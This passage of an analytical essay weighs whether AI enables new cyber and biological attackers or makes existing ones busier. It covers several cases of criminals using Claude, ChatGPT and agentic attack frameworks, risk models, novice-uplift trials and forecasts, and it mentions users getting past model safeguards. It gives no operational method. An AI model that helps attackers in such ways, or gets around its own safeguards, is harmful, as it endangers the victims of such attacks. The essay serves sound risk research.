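Selection could also explain why a user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This weak correlation therefore doesn't establish that beginners had become nearly as dangerous as experts. An unskilled user who asks clumsy questions and gets nowhere may not attract enough attention for a ban, or leave enough detail to classify. The dataset would then contain only the most alarming unskilled users, and skill would seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general.

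Anthropic's results and the forum study can both be right. A few hundred beginners making serious attempts with Claude would be easy to miss among tens of thousands of forum threads. Also, Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who reported success, while Anthropic banned people for what they tried to do, whether or not it worked.

### Four cases

Individual cases can show what the totals can't, provided there is some record of what the attacker could do before.

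Anthropic described one of the clearest cases of a new attacker in its August 2025 threat report. A person in Britain had used Claude to develop several versions of a ransomware program and was offering them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired the program's most important parts without AI, which would mean that AI had enabled a new person to develop ransomware.

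It is less clear that AI had created a new extortionist. The seller could have joined an existing ransomware service without writing any code, as LockBit's affiliates did, and so could the buyers. The AI-written program gave buyers one more option in a market that already had plenty, so it would have added attackers only if it was cheaper or easier to get than the others. Anthropic also judged the seller's skill from conversations with Claude, and someone who lets an AI do all the work may look less skilled than they are.

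In February 2026, Amazon reported a much larger case, in which a Russian-speaking individual or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attackers had limited technical ability. They succeeded mainly against devices with weak passwords and tended to abandon well-defended networks for easier ones.

People with that level of skill could probably have broken into some of these firewalls without AI, since guessing weak passwords is an old attack. They would have struggled to do it in so many countries at once, or to get as far into the networks behind the firewalls. Amazon thought work on this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. That is strong evidence of uplift. But the attackers wanted money, and Amazon did not establish that this was their first crime. They may have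 been existing criminals who went from a few victims a month to hundreds.

In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into customers' accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and ordering mobile lines to resell. The boys had used ChatGPT to help with their software. Given their ages, they were probably new attackers. It is harder to say whether they would have carried out the attack without AI, because they bought the stolen passwords from other people and might have found someone to sell them the software too.

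Young attackers are not necessarily unskilled. In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack that exposed the data of millions of customers of a Japanese internet café chain. He too had used ChatGPT, but newspapers reported that he had taught himself to program as a child and won a prize in a security contest. He may well have been able to carry out the attack without AI.

The best evidence of a beginner gaining a new ability is the case of a man in his twenties from near Tokyo who had no training in computing. In 2023 he got several chatbots to help him write ransomware, which he apparently could not have built before. He said he wanted to make money from it, but police reported no damage. A court gave him a suspended sentence in October 2024. In the terms used for LockBit, he would be among the people who built an attack but never negotiated with a victim.

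| Case | New to this kind of attack? | Could they have done it without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in Britain | Probably new to writing ransomware | Not the program, according to Anthropic, though they could have joined a ransomware service |
| Firewall intrusions | Unknown | Probably some of them, on a much smaller scale |
| Three boys in Japan | Probably | Unclear; they might have bought the software |
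| Man near Tokyo | Apparently | Probably not the program, though he could have bought one |

These cases show that AI has enabled some new attackers, but we can't use them to estimate how many, because police and companies publicise unusual cases. A 15-year-old who uses AI to commit a crime is more likely to make the news than a 40-year-old fraudster who does the same. The list also leaves out attackers who were never caught.

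### The rise since September 2026

The increase in attacks seems to have begun quite suddenly. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but on 22 September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

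The NCSC attributed much of the change to agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which AI agents plan and carry out the stages of an attack after a person has set the goal. Security testers developed them for authorised work, and attackers now run them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency added that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to".

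This comparison is with people who already attack. A tool may give a typical attacker nothing new and still help a beginner a great deal. Would-be attackers also need the low cost and wide availability that the NCSC emphasises. The agency's annual review takes a similar view of who the attackers are. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. That could be correct about today's hostile actors, but it leaves open how many more there will be.

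American agencies have described the same pattern. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, and says the tools let attackers reach more organisations with the same techniques. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, summarises the alerts as describing familiar attacks that move faster and reach further.

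The FBI followed on 5 December with a public warning about AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau identified no people or groups and announced no arrests. It also gave no count of incidents.

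Most of the ARTEX users that companies have identified were already active attackers. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked the tool to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. The security company CrowdStrike linked it to Vapor Panda, another group based in China, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. These two groups could cause a visible rise in attacks without any new attackers. But investigators recognise groups they have tracked before, so a list of identified users will tend to leave out newcomers. The FBI has also found ordinary criminals using ARTEX.

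The spread of ARTEX itself is more suggestive. It was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October. By 24 November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them, about 160 a day, had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). In *ARTEX* (2026), Lake had counted 1,465 exposed hosts at the start of November. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the larger one includes every address seen since June, even if the panel had since gone offline.

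Some of these panels belong to researchers and professional testers. One user may have run ARTEX from several addresses, while others will have hidden theirs. If even one panel in 20 belonged to a separate attacker, there would be about 420 attackers, but nobody knows how many would be new. Anyone with a copy of ARTEX can keep running it and pass it on after the supplier has gone, unlike the customers of a rented exploit kit.

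According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

These reports avoid one weakness in the British evidence. If existing attackers switch from older software to an AI framework, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes up while the total stays the same. Japan's regulator counts breaches whatever tools the attacker used, so a switch alone would not raise its total. Better detection could still raise both counts, because the frameworks are noisy, according to the NCSC, and defenders may notice attacks they would once have missed.

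Still, the regulator counts breached organisations, not attackers. One group running agents around the clock could be behind dozens of reports, and a single break-in at a supplier could lead many of its customers to report a breach. As with exploit kits, the rise could come from new attackers or from existing ones attacking more often. An increase this large would once have been hard to explain without more attackers, but one operator can now attack hundreds of organisations in parallel.

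### How to tell new attackers from busier ones

Arrest records would help if police published how many suspects had no earlier offences. That figure would be misleading on its own, because newcomers are always replacing people who leave cybercrime. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attackers are first-timers in a normal year. If the next year has 1,300 attackers and 600 first-timers, there are 300 more first-timers than normal turnover would explain. Police would need figures from before the new tools appeared, and would have to allow for beginners being easier to catch.

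Investigators could also check whether an attacker's usernames, digital wallets and servers have appeared before. A match is good evidence of an existing attacker, though a new name is only weak evidence of a new person, as the ransomware groups showed. If most of the autumn's attacks led back to known wallets or servers, the case for a wave of newcomers would be much weaker.

With two separate lists of attackers, it would even be possible to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals. If police identify n₁ attackers in a period, security companies identify n₂, and m people are on both lists, then the total is roughly

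*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

The invented figures below show how this could separate the two explanations for a rise in attacks.

| Period | On the police list | On the companies' list | On both | Estimated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| After, if the same people attack more often | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| After, if many new people attack | 200 | 150 | 10 | 3,000 |

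Two lists of the same length overlap less when they come from a larger population. The method has problems with criminals that it doesn't have with fish. Careless attackers are likely to end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if investigators don't notice that two usernames belong to the same person. A large change in the estimate would still be informative if these errors stayed about the same.

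None of this would show that AI was responsible. To show that, investigators need to know what the suspect could do before using AI, and the best source is probably the suspect's own computer. Old code, messages and failed attempts could show whether the suspect had been trying for years or had started a week after installing an AI agent. AI companies also have some of this evidence. Anthropic already assesses the technical skill of the users it bans, so it could publish how many low-skilled users it bans every six months and estimate how many of them had carried out attacks before they started using Claude.

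## Does the problem arise for biological attacks, where attackers are very few?

The problem does arise for biological attacks, and may be more serious there than in cybercrime. In one detailed estimate of how AI could affect bioterrorism, all of the added risk comes from more people being able or willing to attack. But any such estimate rests on very little data, because hardly anyone has attempted a biological attack.

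Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 anthrax letters. But he estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year from one kind of attack, even without any further help from AI. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from the possibility that a single successful attack could kill millions, which has never happened.

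One newcomer who succeeds in causing an epidemic could do more harm than every earlier attacker combined, whereas thousands of unskilled newcomers to fraud may add little to the total harm. An analyst also can't rely on waiting to see whether new attackers appear, because even if the yearly chance of an epidemic rose sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without one.

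### Who counts as able to attack?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt has argued for years that the risk grows with the number of people able to act. Esvelt (2021) told the US Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no actor had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that he expected thousands to gain access in the near future. He was concerned about research that identifies dangerous viruses, rather than AI. He wanted governments to limit how many such viruses scientists know about and how many people can obtain them. A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he predicted that tens of thousands of skilled people would have the necessary information within a decade.

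Suppose each capable person has an independent chance of one in 100 million of causing an epidemic in a given year. If the number of capable people grows from 10,000 to a million, the yearly risk rises from 0.01% to about 1%, even though nobody has become more malicious. This calculation assumes that people who gain the ability are as likely to use it as those who already had it.

The number of attackers also depends heavily on what "able" means. Esvelt counted nobody as able in 2021, while Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could already make a known virus. The figures are compatible because Righetti gives only a 40% chance that any known design could start an epidemic.

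### Righetti's estimate

Righetti considers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without a state or terrorist organisation behind them. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six factors:

*expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share able to succeed in a laboratory × share able to overcome practical obstacles outside it × share who would try that year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does*

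He then imagines an AI system that lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus in a laboratory trial, and also gives satisfactory help with planning an attack. The table shows his central values before and after.

| Group | People | Able in a laboratory | Able to overcome other obstacles | Would try each year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
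| People with a science or technology degree | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 26% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 26% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The estimated risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because Righetti thinks the newcomers are less likely than biology PhDs to attempt an attack. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the 90% range for the second figure is roughly 1,000 to 305,000.

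The last two factors stay the same in this scenario, so a release is no more likely to cause an epidemic, and an epidemic is no deadlier. An analyst who counted only the people able to attack today, and assumed they were no more willing to do so than before, would therefore find no added risk. By Righetti's central values, the share of the risk that comes from PhDs also falls from about three-quarters before the AI system arrives to about a fifth afterwards.

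In a second scenario, AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, even though the number of capable people remains at 981,000.

The laboratory success rate depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in a month's work, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey he draws on, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who persist. An AI system that compressed a year's progress into three months would give four times as many people the chance of success that now takes a year, even if it couldn't help anyone who would give up after a few weeks.

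Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model. The median expert expected a smaller increase in capable people, from 75,000 to 350,000, and a rise in yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers read Righetti's draft first, which may have drawn their answers towards his.

### What novices can do at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested the kind of help to novices that companies' biological thresholds describe, and they seem to disagree.

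Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Participants worked without a teacher for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus.

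Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few people finishing, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The share of participants who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Growing cells was the core task that most people managed, and 69% succeeded at it with AI, compared with 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

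Scale AI, which supplies and tests data for AI developers, worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a study of computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 10 people from non-science backgrounds and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience. They answered difficult biology questions or solved longer problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours.

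AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

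Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In computer-based tasks, participants can submit whatever the model suggests, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Laboratory work requires a novice to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows technique better than text does.

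The results also depend on how they were scored. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while the main laboratory result counted only people who completed all three tasks. As in RAND's cyber trial, people can make progress on individual steps without raising the completion rate.

An attacker has to get expert-level advice and be able to act on it. The computer study shows how many people could get the advice, and the laboratory trial shows how many could act on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing, and their data support this. In mid-2025, however, a lack of practical skill still kept most of those people from becoming capable attackers.

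Active Site's main result also suggests that the models of that time fell short of Righetti's scenario. He assumes a 10-percentage-point increase in the share who succeed, but in the trial, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. However, his scenario involves a complete procedure over three months, whereas the trial used separate tasks over eight weeks. Both trials also tested models from 2025, so they provide little evidence about how many people the models of late 2026 could enable.

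The group without AI had a 6.6% success rate, well above the 1% that Righetti assumes for science graduates today. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks. But if more people are already capable than he assumes, today's risk is higher and AI can make fewer additional people capable.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have quantified the step from capable novices to epidemics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the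 institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Respondents to the survey estimated total risk, which they could do without estimating how many people might attack. One question came closer to addressing that number, because respondents had to assume that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25%, about four times the original figure, although the number of people able to make the virus would have risen far more than fourfold.

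*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters to predict the Active Site result. The median forecaster expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters who had underestimated AI on a written test overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. After 65 of them learned the result, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

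The forecasters also considered how they would react to future trials with better results.

| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median yearly risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% and rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed. The forecasters therefore seem to attribute most of today's risk to causes that don't depend on novices, such as skilled scientists or laboratory accidents, which the question included. That would explain why five times as many capable novices only roughly doubled the total risk.

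The line also suggests that forecasters expect each additional capable person to add about the same risk. If they thought easier attacks would make people much more willing to try, the risk should rise faster and faster, but it speeds up only slightly. Righetti, by contrast, doubles the share of people without PhDs who would try.

### Would more people want to attack?

Righetti reviews the arguments over whether people would be willing to carry out biological attacks, drawing on earlier research and interviews with experts. Many experts doubt that wider capability would lead to many attempts. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and bombs get that attention more easily. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from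 person to person, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

The other side replies that past interest in biological attacks understates future interest, because people rarely pursue what they believe is impossible. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Some extreme ideologies also welcome mass death, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about.

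Public records may understate even today's interest in biological attacks, since they miss plots that people abandoned or the police kept quiet. The public record implies about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

The table uses Righetti's central values to show how much the yearly chance of an epidemic depends on this dispute. It covers four combinations of his assumptions, and its totals are slightly higher than those from his simulations because they come from multiplying central values.

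| | Willingness unchanged | Willingness doubled among people without PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability unchanged | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Ability increased by AI | 0.69% | 1.14% |

If the sceptics are right that AI won't make anyone more willing to attack, the risk still rises more than fourfold. A shortage of willing people keeps the risk low, but the risk still grows as more of those people become able to succeed. The sceptics' argument works only if the people who gain the ability are much less willing than those who already have it. Righetti already assumes they are much less willing, by a factor of ten for science graduates. The dispute over whether capability creates intent affects a little under half of the increase he predicts.

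Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, supports parts of both arguments. It spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. After several failed attempts to make biological weapons, it turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult was clearly willing to carry out a biological attack but lacked the ability. If a tool had supplied that ability, Aum would have become a newly enabled biological attacker.

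But Aum also attempted something it couldn't do, so difficulty doesn't deter everyone. If the most determined groups try anyway, those put off by the difficulty may be less committed and quicker to give up. Aum's case doesn't show how many groups are put off, because a group that never starts leaves no record. Righetti's estimate also doesn't cover organisations like Aum, which had far more than five people working on weapons.

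The 2001 anthrax letters may have come from a different kind of attacker. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, who would already have had the skill and needed no new tool. A sceptic could add that even an expert used a disease that doesn't spread between people. The other side could answer that an anthrax researcher would use anthrax because he had it. One case can't show whether expertise gave the attacker the idea of an attack or only the means.

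The historical record also can't establish how often such people attack. Righetti's rate for biology PhDs implies about one attempt worldwide every 22 years. In the past 25 years, there has been one attempt if the anthrax letters count, and no known attempt if only contagious diseases count. Both counts fit his rate, and neither would be very surprising if the true rate were three times higher or lower.

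### How far the evidence from cybercrime carries over

The market for denial-of-service attacks is some evidence that people are more willing to attack when attacking is easier. Many of its customers weren't after money, and the loss of even one forum's adverts seems to have deterred some of them. But many also believed the attacks were legal, and nobody could believe that about releasing a disease. Greater ease may also make people more willing to carry out biological attacks, but almost certainly not by the same amount.

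Exploit kits and ransomware services are weaker evidence about biological attacks, because they grew by making money. Bioterrorism brings in no ransom to share, so people have much less reason to sell help with the steps a beginner can't manage. Each failed attempt also takes weeks of work and gives the police another chance to notice.

Competition among attackers limits the harm from additional phishers, but it offers no comparable protection against biological attacks, because even a thousand failed attempts to start an epidemic do not prevent someone else from succeeding.

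Bottlenecks also limit biological attacks. A novice who learns laboratory skills from an AI model still needs materials, much as bank thieves still needed money launderers. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought that controls at such bottlenecks could work even if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. They expected the yearly risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI without changing how many people wanted to attack.
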